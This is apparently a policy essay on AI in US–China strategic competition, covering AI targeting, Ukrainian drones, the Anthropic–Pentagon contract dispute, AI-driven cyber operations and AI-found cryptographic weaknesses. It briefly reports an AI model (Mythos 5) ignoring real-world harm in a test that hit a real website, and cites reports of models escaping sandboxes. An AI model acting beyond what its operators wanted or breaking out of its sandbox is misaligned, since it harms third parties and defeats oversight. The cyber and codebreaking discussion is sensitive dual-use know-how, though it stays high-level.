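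The evidence that AI makes strikes more accurate is weak. On the first day, the United States hit a girls' school in Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, and Breaking Defense at 175 or more. News reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon has not published its findings, so it is unclear how much AI contributed. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, says such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI that copies existing procedures will make the same errors faster. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examines early American experiments with AI targeting in Somalia and finds no evidence that it reduced civilian harm.

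### Ukraine's drones

The war in Ukraine is a longer test, and analysts disagree about the result. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the changes there amount to a revolution in military affairs, a structural shift in how wars are fought. War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, counters that small drones steered through an onboard camera reportedly account for only 10 to 15 percent of destroyed vehicles, and that most of their strikes hit vehicles that mines or missiles have already stopped. Ukraine can make about 4 million drones a year, but it still relies on conventional munitions for most of its long-range and precision strikes.

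A count of destroyed vehicles probably understates the drones' effect, because drones also kill infantry and the fear of them keeps vehicles away from the front. But Salinas and LeVay (2026), in *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?*, raise the same doubt about Ukraine that Biddle raised about Iraq, namely that a weapon can look unbeatable because the armies facing it manoeuvre badly. Fried (2025), in *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, doubts that drones will dominate in the long term, because counter-drone measures are developing rapidly.

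Much of this evidence concerns cheap drones rather than AI, because people have piloted most of them. AI helps some drones keep following a target after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Mandle (2026), who thinks drones have not yet transformed war, accepts that full autonomy might. One pilot could then control many drones, and both the quality of the software and the number of drones would matter much more. Chinese companies already make most of the world's small commercial drones.

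### The Pentagon and the PLA

American forces have used AI in war on a scale that nobody has shown the PLA to match. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy based on the view that moving too slowly is riskier than moving imperfectly. The department has since made Maven a permanent part of its budget and asked for $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system in 2027. CSIS estimates that Maven has about 80,000 users, but it calculated that number by applying Palantir's own claim about growth to an earlier figure of 20,000.

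Kahl and Mitre argue in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* that China has a structural advantage. They say American security agencies buy slowly, resist changes in how they work and don't get early access to the newest models, while China's policy of military-civil fusion requires companies to share useful technology with the armed forces. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) also describes the American problem as institutional rather than technological.

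Public evidence of what the PLA does with this advantage is thin. The Cipher Brief cites an analysis by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, which found that DeepSeek's models are part of the PLA's effort to modernise military healthcare. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Norinco, a state arms maker, had unveiled a combat-support vehicle powered by DeepSeek. Both examples show that the PLA can easily get commercial models, though they don't show that Chinese commanders can use AI in a fight. The PLA can run an open-weight model on its own computers, with no cloud connection, and adapt it without asking the company that made it.

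### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon had to negotiate with Anthropic over how it could use the company's AI model, Claude. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a $200 million contract that barred using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. During renegotiation, the Pentagon demanded the right to "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then named the company a supply chain risk, a label it had previously used only for foreign adversaries, which obliges contractors to remove Claude from their work for the department. President Trump also told all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic sued, and early rulings have been mixed.

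Segal points out that during the dispute, American forces were using Claude in their operations against Iran. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) confirm in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used it through Maven.

The Pentagon has a serious argument that in a democracy, elected officials and the law should decide how the armed forces fight, and that a commander can't base plans on a tool whose maker might object during a war. But the maker knows best where its model is unreliable, and a company is normally free to turn down a contract whose terms it dislikes. The Pentagon could have changed suppliers without the designation, which Segal describes as an apparent attempt to punish Anthropic and intimidate other firms. If the designation makes laboratories warier of military work, the United States could keep its lead in models but find it harder to turn that lead into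 military strength.

Switching AI models may do the Pentagon little direct harm. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to provide their models on classified networks, and Palantir says its software works with any company's model. But Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said he couldn't simply turn on other models, because connecting one to classified systems takes a lot of work. He promised that the department would never again depend on a single model.

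## How AI changes the value of cyber power

A better AI model could increase a state's power soonest through cyber operations. These need no new factories and few soldiers, and much of the work is reading and writing software, which the best models do very well. But according to two influential theories of cyber conflict, even expert hackers rarely settle disputes between states. Some of the reasons for this would apply equally to AI.

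### Why cyberattacks seldom force concessions

Most state hacking is espionage, which works best when the victim never notices. Sabotage is rarer. In the best-known case, the United States and Israel apparently built Stuxnet, a program that damaged the machines enriching uranium at Iran's Natanz plant. In wartime, cyberattacks can also cut an enemy's communications while troops advance. Russia attacked Georgian websites during its 2008 invasion. About an hour before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, it disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network that Ukraine's armed forces used.

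Forcing a rival to give something up is much harder, as the political scientist Erik Gartzke argued in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013). A target gives in only if it believes that the attacker can do serious harm, and it has good reason to suspect a bluff. The attacker could prove its ability by revealing the weakness it would use, but the target would then fix that weakness. Gartzke calls such weapons "use and lose" capabilities. He contrasts them with stealth aircraft, which stayed effective after foreign governments learned that the United States had them, because countermeasures were slow to develop. Attackers also can't stay anonymous if they want concessions, because the target has to know whom to give in to.

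An attacker could strike without making a threat first, but most of the damage would be temporary. Engineers would restore the electricity or restart the phone network, and the balance of power would be the same as before. Gartzke imagines Japanese planes at Pearl Harbor dropping bombs that disabled American ships for only hours, days or weeks. Japan would have started a war and gained almost nothing, unless it was ready to invade immediately. He concludes that cyberattacks mostly help states that can follow them with physical force, so they favour countries that are already strong.

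In *The Subversive Trilemma*, Maschmeyer (2021) expects most cyber operations to be "too slow, too low in intensity, or too unreliable" to achieve much. Hackers work in secret, through systems that somebody else designed. They want speed (a short time between starting an operation and seeing its effects), intensity (severe effects on many systems) and control over the effects, but improving one usually makes the others worse. A rushed operation leaves little time to study the target, so mistakes and discovery become more likely. A larger operation gives more people a chance to notice it, and a careful one can take years.

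Healey (2022) objected that this judgement leaves out several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) accepted that states can use cyber operations in many strategic settings, but replied that these operations tend to work less well the more important and urgent the goal is.

### Stuxnet, Ukraine and American infrastructure

Stuxnet supports both theories fairly well. According to Maschmeyer, it took five years to develop. It still spread far beyond Natanz, apparently by accident, and a Belarusian antivirus firm discovered it in 2010. It probably broke about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those installed. That damage was physical and permanent, which Gartzke tends to play down, but Iran replaced the machines and kept enriching uranium. The Cato Institute notes that American cyber operations against North Korean missile tests avoided escalation but also failed to halt that country's weapons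 programme.

Russia's operations in Ukraine are a harder test of the trilemma. Maschmeyer chose them because Russia's hackers were among the best in the world, knew Ukrainian systems well and had years to practise. He examined five major disruptive operations before the 2022 invasion and found that they were of limited use. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers, but only for a few hours. The NotPetya attack of 2017 was far more intense, causing perhaps $10 billion of damage, but it spread out of control to companies around the world, including some in Russia. Despite these operations, Ukraine kept its ties with the European Union. The satellite attack of 2022 was combined with a ground invasion, as Gartzke recommends, but the army still failed to take Kyiv.

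China's activities in the United States fit the theories less well. In February 2024 US agencies said Chinese state hackers, whom they call Volt Typhoon, had entered the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications organisations and stayed in some of them for at least five years. The agencies believed the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war, a practice analysts call pre-positioning. China denied it. The trilemma predicts such patience for an attack that has to be both severe and reliable.

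By Gartzke's reasoning, discovery should have made this threat nearly worthless. But the agencies could not be sure they had found every intruder. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the intrusions at a private meeting, and that the Americans present took this as a warning about Taiwan. A capability can therefore survive exposure if the target can't remove all of it. Nobody knows whether the threat would deter the United States, though, and cutting off an American city's water could make Washington more willing to fight.

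### What the new models can do

According to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), state-linked groups were already using AI tools in cyber operations by early 2026. But Pruet and colleagues still listed as an open question how much AI would reduce the resources needed for such attacks. Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview provided evidence that partly answered this question.

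Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview, which began on 7 April 2026, let organisations such as Apple, Google and Microsoft repair their software before others had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had remained for 27 years in an operating system known for its security.

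In independent tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025 (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). It was also the first model to complete AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version later completed a second simulation, which involves industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts.

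*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), by the security expert Bruce Schneier, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and complains that Anthropic won't release its data. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* also notes that weaker models have beaten stronger ones when engineers built the weaker models into specialised systems. These are good reasons to doubt that the best model guarantees the best results at finding flaws, but they don't cast doubt on AISI's simulations, which tested whether a model could carry out a long attack from start to finish.

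In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and in February it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend. Anthropic has since released a successor to Mythos Preview that is even better at finding flaws, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*.

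### How far behind China is

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026. They turned off the American models' safeguards so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The table combines the joint results on the 32-step simulation with AISI's earlier results.

| Model | Complete attacks | Average steps (of 32) |
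|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Best American models, July 2026 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

On average, Kimi K3 completed slightly more steps of the attack than Opus 4.6, which came out in February, about five months before Kimi K3. This average is a better guide to the lag than Kimi K3's one full completion, which would suggest little more than three months because Moonshot announced the model exactly 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. With only ten attempts, one success is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent.

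A second test, in which models had to turn 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks, suggests a larger gap. The best American models reached the most serious level on an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none. UK AISI and CAISI call their results preliminary, and they could use only this test to estimate Kimi K3's overall cyber ability. The evidence still points to an American lead of at least several months in cyber, roughly the same as the lead in models generally.

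None of the simulations had people defending the network, and setting off alarms did not count against the models. The simulations show that AI can attack small, poorly defended networks once it has access. It is unknown whether AI could do the same to a well-guarded power company.

### Whether AI escapes the trilemma

AI should help most with speed. Hackers need months or years to prepare an operation largely because they have to learn how an unfamiliar system works, and a model can read the system's software much faster. A state would still face a trade-off between speed, intensity and control, but it could prepare an operation as intense and controlled as Stuxnet sooner, or prepare many such operations at once.

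Analysing software faster would not remove every delay in cyber operations. War on the Rocks attributes US Cyber Command's slowness to an organisation built for patient intelligence work. Operations that could help within hours of a crisis take weeks or months, and a better AI model would not change who has to approve them. Sabotage also requires knowledge of particular machines, which may not be in any file the attacker can reach.

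AI could make cyber operations harder to control, because an agent that acts without supervision can do things its operators never wanted. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in a July test that affected a real website. A government that kept a person in charge of every step would reduce this risk but lose much of AI's speed.

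### The race between finding and patching

Discovering a software flaw can help an attacker break into a system or help the software's maker write a patch, an update that removes the flaw. The flaw remains useful to attackers until the maker finds it, writes the patch and gets users to install it. How long a lead in cyberspace lasts therefore depends on who gets the better AI model first and how quickly defenders complete these steps.

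Defenders had Mythos Preview for about nine weeks before Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, a release that Space Daily's *Claude Fable 5 is the first Mythos-class AI released to the public* (2026) dates to June. That was long enough for some defenders, such as Mozilla, which fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Because browsers usually update themselves, most users would have been protected from those flaws fairly soon.

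The maintainers of free, open-source software, many of them volunteers, had more trouble. By 22 May, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to them, of which they had patched 75. A patch for a serious flaw took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. By 2 November, Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) listed 5,087 reported flaws in open-source software and 629 known patches. At that rate, about 21 patches a week since the April announcement, patching the other 4,458 would take about four years. The real rate is probably higher, since maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it, but a head start of nine weeks was too short for this kind of software.

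If attackers and defenders get a model at the same time, attackers have the advantage at first. Suppose an attacker needs two days to exploit a flaw, while the software's maker needs 14 days to write a patch and users take another 30 to install it. The attacker can then exploit the flaw for 42 days. If updates installed automatically on the day they were released, the attacker would have only 12 days. In this example, quick installation helps defenders more than any improvement in writing patches could.

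AI can help defenders catch up. Companies used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own software in three weeks. Makers can also check new programs before releasing them, so the long-term balance may favour defence. But hospitals and power stations often can't stop their machines for an update, and some of their equipment is decades old. Safeguards on American models can block attackers' requests, while Kimi K3, which anyone can download, did not refuse the testers' requests. These safeguards can also hinder defenders. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 blocked 55 percent fewer requests in early tests, and that the company says its protection is no weaker.

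The longest advantage goes to an attacker who gets the model first and keeps its discoveries secret. RAND researchers estimated in 2017 that outsiders discovered only about 5.7 percent of such secret flaws each year. If an operation depended on four of them, the chance that all four remained secret after a year would be

(1 − 0.057)^4 ≈ 0.79

AI could make these secrets expire much faster, because many people with similar models will search the same software. If 5.7 percent came to light every month instead, the chance would fall to

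(1 − 0.057)^(4 × 12) ≈ 0.06

Nobody has measured the new rate, so the second calculation is only an illustration, but there are signs of a change. The security company VulnCheck counted 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them, and says researchers using AI increasingly report the same discoveries. Patching keeps new intruders out but does not remove one who is already inside, which is another reason China's pre-positioning could outlast an American lead.

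### Could a lead produce a disabling first blow?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that AI could give a state "subnuclear dominance", meaning the power to subdue its rivals without disturbing nuclear deterrence. One of its examples is a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure.

Most objections to earlier cyberattacks would not apply to such a weapon. A superintelligence might prepare thousands of operations at once, each as carefully as the makers of Stuxnet prepared theirs. If these operations physically broke machinery across a whole country, engineers could not repair everything quickly, because replacing a single large power transformer can take more than a year, so the damage would last long enough to change the balance of power. An attacker that wanted to win a war rather than bargain would not have to reveal the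 weapon beforehand.

Today's models are a long way from this. Thousands of successful operations against different, defended systems would be far harder than one simulated attack on an undefended network. The attacker also couldn't rehearse the whole attack, and a partial failure would leave it at war with an enemy that could still fight. If that enemy were China, it would also have nuclear weapons, unless the attack somehow disabled those too.

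The other difficulty is time, because a government with a lead of about five months would have to prepare the attack, decide to use it and send in its armed forces before its rival caught up or patched too many of the flaws. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) says that models like Mythos could widen differences in cyber capability "overnight", but forecasts that China will develop comparable technology. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already finishing a similar model when Anthropic announced Mythos, so even the American lead was not exclusive to one company.

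A state that wanted to use its lead for compellence would still have to display it. Gartzke himself suggests that a strong state can "reveal and replace", showing one capability while preparing another. AI could greatly reduce what the state loses by doing this. If a model found new flaws faster than the rival could fix them, its owner could reveal one as proof and keep the rest. As with a stealth aircraft, knowing about the threat would not be enough to stop it. Published test results already show American capability without revealing any particular flaw. But Beijing can also learn from them what to prepare for, and the threat would weaken as soon as China could find the same flaws itself.

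The United States has so far used much of its visible lead for defence, which makes attack harder. Chinese companies run a great deal of the same open-source software as American ones, so every patch they install from Project Glasswing protects them too. A patch may also close a route that American spies were using. A short lead is probably still most useful for espionage, because patching a flaw doesn't recover files that a spy has already copied.

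## Quantum technology and codebreaking

Software makers can patch a flaw in one program, but a weakness in the mathematics of encryption affects every program that uses it. For thirty years, the main worry about the encryption that protects the internet was that somebody would build a quantum computer large enough to break it, which nobody has done yet. But in December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of that encryption while testing unreleased AI models.

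### Sensing, communication and computing

Quantum sensors use atoms to measure gravity, rotation and magnetic fields. Their measurements are very steady because all atoms of one kind are identical and respond in the same way. A state could use these sensors to navigate when an enemy jams satellite signals, to find tunnels and perhaps one day to detect submarines. Boeing flew an aircraft with a quantum navigation sensor for four hours in 2024, and the US Space Force put one on its X-37B spaceplane in August 2025. Chinese researchers have tested gravity sensors on ships and magnetic sensors on drones. Neither country publishes enough about its military sensors for outsiders to rank them.

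Quantum communication mostly means sending encryption keys as single particles of light. An eavesdropper who measures the particles disturbs them, so the sender and receiver can detect the intrusion. China has a clear lead. It launched the first quantum communication satellite in 2016, opened a 2,000-kilometre line between Beijing and Shanghai in 2017, and shared keys with a station in South Africa, almost 13,000 kilometres away, in work published in 2025. The United States has nothing similar, partly by choice. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's most sensitive networks, advises against the method because it needs special equipment and doesn't prove who is at the other end. Long lines also need relay stations, where a spy could steal the keys, and even a perfect network would protect only China's own secrets.

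Quantum computers could help design materials and medicines, and a large one could be used to decrypt other countries' secrets. They work with qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1 until measured. Qubits are error-prone, so engineers spread each piece of information across many physical qubits to form a more reliable "logical" qubit. A logical qubit's distance indicates how many errors it can survive. A distance-3 logical qubit can survive any single error, and a distance-7 one can survive any three.

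The two countries are close in superconducting machines, which use tiny circuits cooled to almost absolute zero. In December 2024 Google announced a distance-7 logical qubit that was more reliable than smaller ones, and a group in Hefei matched it about a year later. On 4 December 2026, the Hefei group and colleagues at Tsinghua University published a result that may be a Chinese first. According to Wang Min in *China Science Daily* (2026), they performed a complete set of basic operations, called Clifford gates, on logical qubits in the 107-qubit superconducting machine Zuchongzhi 3.2.

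The result is less impressive than it sounds. Ordinary computers can easily simulate Clifford gates, so a useful machine needs another kind of operation, which the team has not yet added. The logical qubits were only distance 3. The gate that links two of them had an average fidelity of 0.643, where 1 would be perfect, and codebreaking takes billions of operations in a row. Xinhua reported only the much better figures, 0.84 to 0.91, for moving information around the chip. Zhu Xiaobo, one of the team's leaders, said physical errors would have to fall by about half before larger logical qubits made these gates clearly more reliable.

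The United States appears to be ahead in neutral-atom machines, which hold single atoms in place with lasers. Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, report that such machines have run error-corrected operations on up to 500 qubits. Researchers have also trapped 6,100 atoms at once, though without using them to compute. China is working on this approach too. Bradley (2026), in *China unveils first-of-its-kind 'dual-core' quantum computer*, describes a machine that pairs two arrays of atoms. China Daily's *Breakthrough unveiled in quantum computing* (2026) describes a Chinese computer that takes a third approach, using light, and that researchers can access online. Overall the United States probably has a modest lead, but the gap between the two countries is much smaller than the progress either still has to make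 to build a machine that could break encryption.

### How a quantum computer would break encryption

Two computers that share no secret in advance can agree on a secret key by using public-key encryption, in which each user publishes one key and keeps a related one private. In RSA, a widely used system, the public key contains a huge number made by multiplying two secret prime numbers. Multiplying the primes is easy, but no published method lets an ordinary computer recover them from a 2,048-bit (617-digit) number in a reasonable time.

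In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found that a quantum computer could factor a public key by looking for a repeating pattern. If the key is 15, a toy example, dividing the powers of 2 (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on) by 15 leaves remainders of 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, 1. The pattern repeats every four steps. Half of four is two, so the next step is to calculate 2², which is 4. The numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15.

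For a real key, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to list. A quantum computer can work on all the powers together and then make the possible answers interfere like waves, so that the wrong ones mostly cancel out and a measurement reveals the pattern's length. Shor's method also breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, a newer public-key system with shorter keys. It doesn't break ciphers such as AES, which scramble the message once both sides have a key, but a spy who breaks the public-key step gets that key and can read the message.

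### A smaller machine than anyone expected

The estimated size of the quantum computer needed to break RSA encryption has fallen quickly. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million qubits. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025), Gidney cut this to less than a million, assuming the same hardware. For years researchers had thought the calculation needed at least one logical qubit for every bit of the key. Gidney improved a 2024 method that avoids this requirement by working with remainders from many small primes and calculating only approximately. He also packed idle qubits more tightly.

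*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) then estimated that fewer than half a million qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in minutes. For RSA, Cain and colleagues describe neutral-atom machines with only 11,000 to 14,000 qubits, but these would take years to break a single key. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026), by Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, mostly at the French company Alice & Bob, gives the lowest estimate for breaking an RSA key within days. Cat qubits are superconducting circuits designed so that one of the two main kinds of error almost never happens.

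| Estimate | Key | Type of qubit | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | Superconducting | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Superconducting | under 1 million | under a week |
| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Superconducting | under 500,000 | minutes |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Neutral atoms | about 26,000 | about 10 days |
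| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | RSA-2048 | Neutral atoms | about 102,000 | 97 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | Cat | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

The drop from 20 million qubits to under a million is solid evidence of progress because only the method changed. The lower estimates depend on better hardware. The cat-qubit estimate assumes that a qubit can go about a hundred years without the rarer kind of error, far longer than anyone has measured. If it could go only an hour, the machine would need about 45,000 qubits. Alice & Bob and Oratomic, the company behind the neutral-atom estimate, also want to sell the machines they describe. But even if both companies' estimates are too optimistic by a factor of ten, the requirement would be far below what experts expected in 2019.

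The qubits can be split between connected modules rather than housed in one device. Xue and Covey (2026), in *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor*, calculate that this would add only about 10 percent to the running time, provided the links were fast enough.

Outsiders may soon find it harder to follow this progress. Babbush and colleagues withheld their method and published a mathematical proof that it works. They argue that the field should stop publishing the details of better attacks. That is sensible, but unpublished estimates may then be better than the best public one.

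### Why recorded messages matter now

A spy can record encrypted messages today and read them once a capable machine exists. The NSA says that adversaries are already doing this, in an advisory quoted by Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. A government therefore has to switch to new encryption well before anyone builds the machine. The cryptographer Michele Mosca turned this into a simple sum. Suppose that secrets must stay safe for 10 years, the switch takes 5 years, and a rival will have a capable machine in 12. The exposure is

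10 + 5 − 12 = 3 years

Messages the government sends after year 2 must still be secret when the machine arrives in year 12, but the government won't finish switching until year 5. The rival can therefore read three years of messages while they still matter. If the government finished by year 2, the exposure would be zero. If the machine arrived in year 8, the exposure would be seven years, including two years of messages that the government has already sent.

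The first such machine could break about 116 RSA keys a year, at 3.14 days per key, or about 8,500 elliptic-curve keys a year, at the hour or so each that Pappalardo and colleagues estimate. Modern websites usually create a new elliptic-curve key for every visit, so the machine's owner would have to choose carefully which recordings to attack. Forging signatures might be a better use of the machine, because a single stolen signing key could let an attacker send out fake software updates that millions of computers would trust.

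Post-quantum cryptography limits what the owner of a codebreaking quantum computer could gain. It runs on ordinary computers and relies on mathematical problems that Shor's method doesn't solve. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first post-quantum standards in 2024. The most important, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. About 70 percent of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order brought the US government's deadline for switching forward from 2035 to 2030. A country that builds a codebreaking machine in the mid-2030s might be able to use it mostly on old messages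 and on equipment that was never upgraded.

### How AI entered codebreaking

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a post-quantum signature method that NIST was considering as a standard. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, working with an Anthropic researcher who was not a lattice expert, found the attack in about 60 hours for about $100,000. It discovered a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that earlier researchers had known would be useful but had not found. The attack cut the work needed to break the smallest version of HAWK from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but they would have needed keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers had thought. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

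Claude also improved an attack on AES by a factor of 200 to 800, but only on a version with seven of its ten rounds of scrambling. The attacker would also need the victim to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, which is impossible in practice. Two researchers then spent almost a month checking that the attack was right. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), in *some notes about anthropics new results*, writes that anyone can test a complete attack like the one on HAWK by running the code, whereas experts have to check a theoretical speed-up. This could slow down a government using AI for codebreaking, though it could start with the attacks it can test by running them.

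Green also thought AI had arrived at a good time, because the world was already replacing its public-key systems and AI could test the new ones before everyone depended on them (quoted in Willison, 2026). Four months later, on 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the kind of lattice used in ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which made his argument look both wise and a little optimistic.

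The attack is nowhere near practical. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of outside cryptographers, found that it would take more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the smallest versions of the standards, vastly more than the best attacks already known. Cryptographers are worried because security would grow much more slowly than they had believed if someone enlarged the lattices in a certain way, and they expect the attack to improve. They still recommend switching to the new standards, preferably combined with a method that relies on different mathematics.

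### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

Two days later the NSA told the operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The NSA and two other agencies also said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Many people assumed the warning was about the lattice attack, but Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said on 3 December that the discovery was about other algorithms. He said it was new and valid, and that his agency had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. He didn't expect criminals to be able to use it.

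On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned.

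| Cryptography | What researchers found with AI | In use? | Broken in practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK | Attack that halves its effective key strength | No | Smallest version badly weakened |
| AES | Faster attack on 7 of 10 rounds | Full version, almost everywhere | No |
| ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Theoretical quantum attack | Yes, increasingly | No |
| Unnamed algorithms | Undisclosed mathematical weaknesses | Yes | Not public |

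The unnamed algorithms are probably public-key systems, since post-quantum standards replace those. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer whom Tsai quotes, suspects 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect a large share of web traffic and most cryptocurrencies. He also thinks the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the NSA mentioned no breakthrough in quantum hardware. Both are educated guesses. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, but Bitcoin still fell sharply. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes a US official as saying, "Bank accounts are not being drained."

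If Valsorda is right, Mosca's sum looks much worse. The 12 years in the example were the time until a rival built a quantum computer. For an attack that ran on ordinary computers, the relevant time would be how long the rival took to discover it and make it practical. If that took one year, the exposure would be 10 + 5 − 1 = 14 years, including messages sent over the previous nine years.

### How long a codebreaking lead can last

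Weaknesses in ciphers used to stay secret for a long time. In 1974, IBM researchers discovered a powerful attack on ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Academics didn't publish it until about 1990. In 2026, two companies found weaknesses in widely used cryptography within months of each other. Anyone with a similar AI model might do the same, and the best public Chinese models are only about six months behind the American ones.

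This coincidence is limited evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI are close neighbours that hire from the same small group of people, so one discovery in San Francisco and one in Hangzhou would be stronger evidence. The companies also did not say that they had found the same weaknesses. But if they found different ones, there may be many more to find, which would not make secrecy easier. Finally, their models were unreleased, and China could be a year or more behind those.

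The warning itself may help rivals, much as Hiroshima spurred the Soviet bomb project. Chinese researchers now know that the weaknesses exist and can guess where to look from what the NSA tells people to stop using. Washington could hardly have avoided this, because it can't persuade thousands of organisations to replace their encryption without saying that something is wrong.

The United States could still gain a temporary advantage in espionage. Chinese government systems use SM2, a national standard that also relies on a 256-bit elliptic curve. If the weakness affects such curves in general, the NSA might be able to read some Chinese messages, including recorded ones, until Beijing replaces SM2. That could take years, since China began work on its own post-quantum standards in 2025. No public evidence shows that the NSA can read messages protected by SM2.

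### What codebreaking has decided

The most famous precedent is the breaking of Enigma, the machine Germany used to encrypt military messages in the Second World War. Polish mathematicians first broke it in 1932, and British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read Enigma messages on a huge scale during the war. Harry Hinsley, who worked there and later wrote the official history of British intelligence, estimated that their work shortened the war by at least two years, but he didn't claim that the Allies would otherwise have lost.

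The Allies' advantage also came and went. In February 1942 the German navy added a rotor to the Enigma machines on its Atlantic submarines, and Bletchley Park could barely read their messages for ten months. Meanwhile, German codebreakers read much of the Allied traffic about convoys. On Crete in 1941, the British commander knew from decrypted messages that German paratroopers were coming, but he still lost the island. American codebreakers had a clearer effect at Midway in 1942, when they told Admiral Nimitz where the Japanese fleet would attack. Nimitz still needed aircraft carriers to act on the warning, and their planes sank four Japanese carriers.

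Codebreaking, like most cyber weapons, is poorly suited to compelling a rival by threat, because the threat reveals the secret. It can still win concessions in negotiations. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, Japan wanted seven tons of battleships for every ten American tons. American codebreakers read a telegram in which Tokyo told its delegation to accept six if necessary, so the American negotiators held out for six and got it. This was clearly a strategic advantage, though a limited one, and Japan abandoned the limits in the 1930s.

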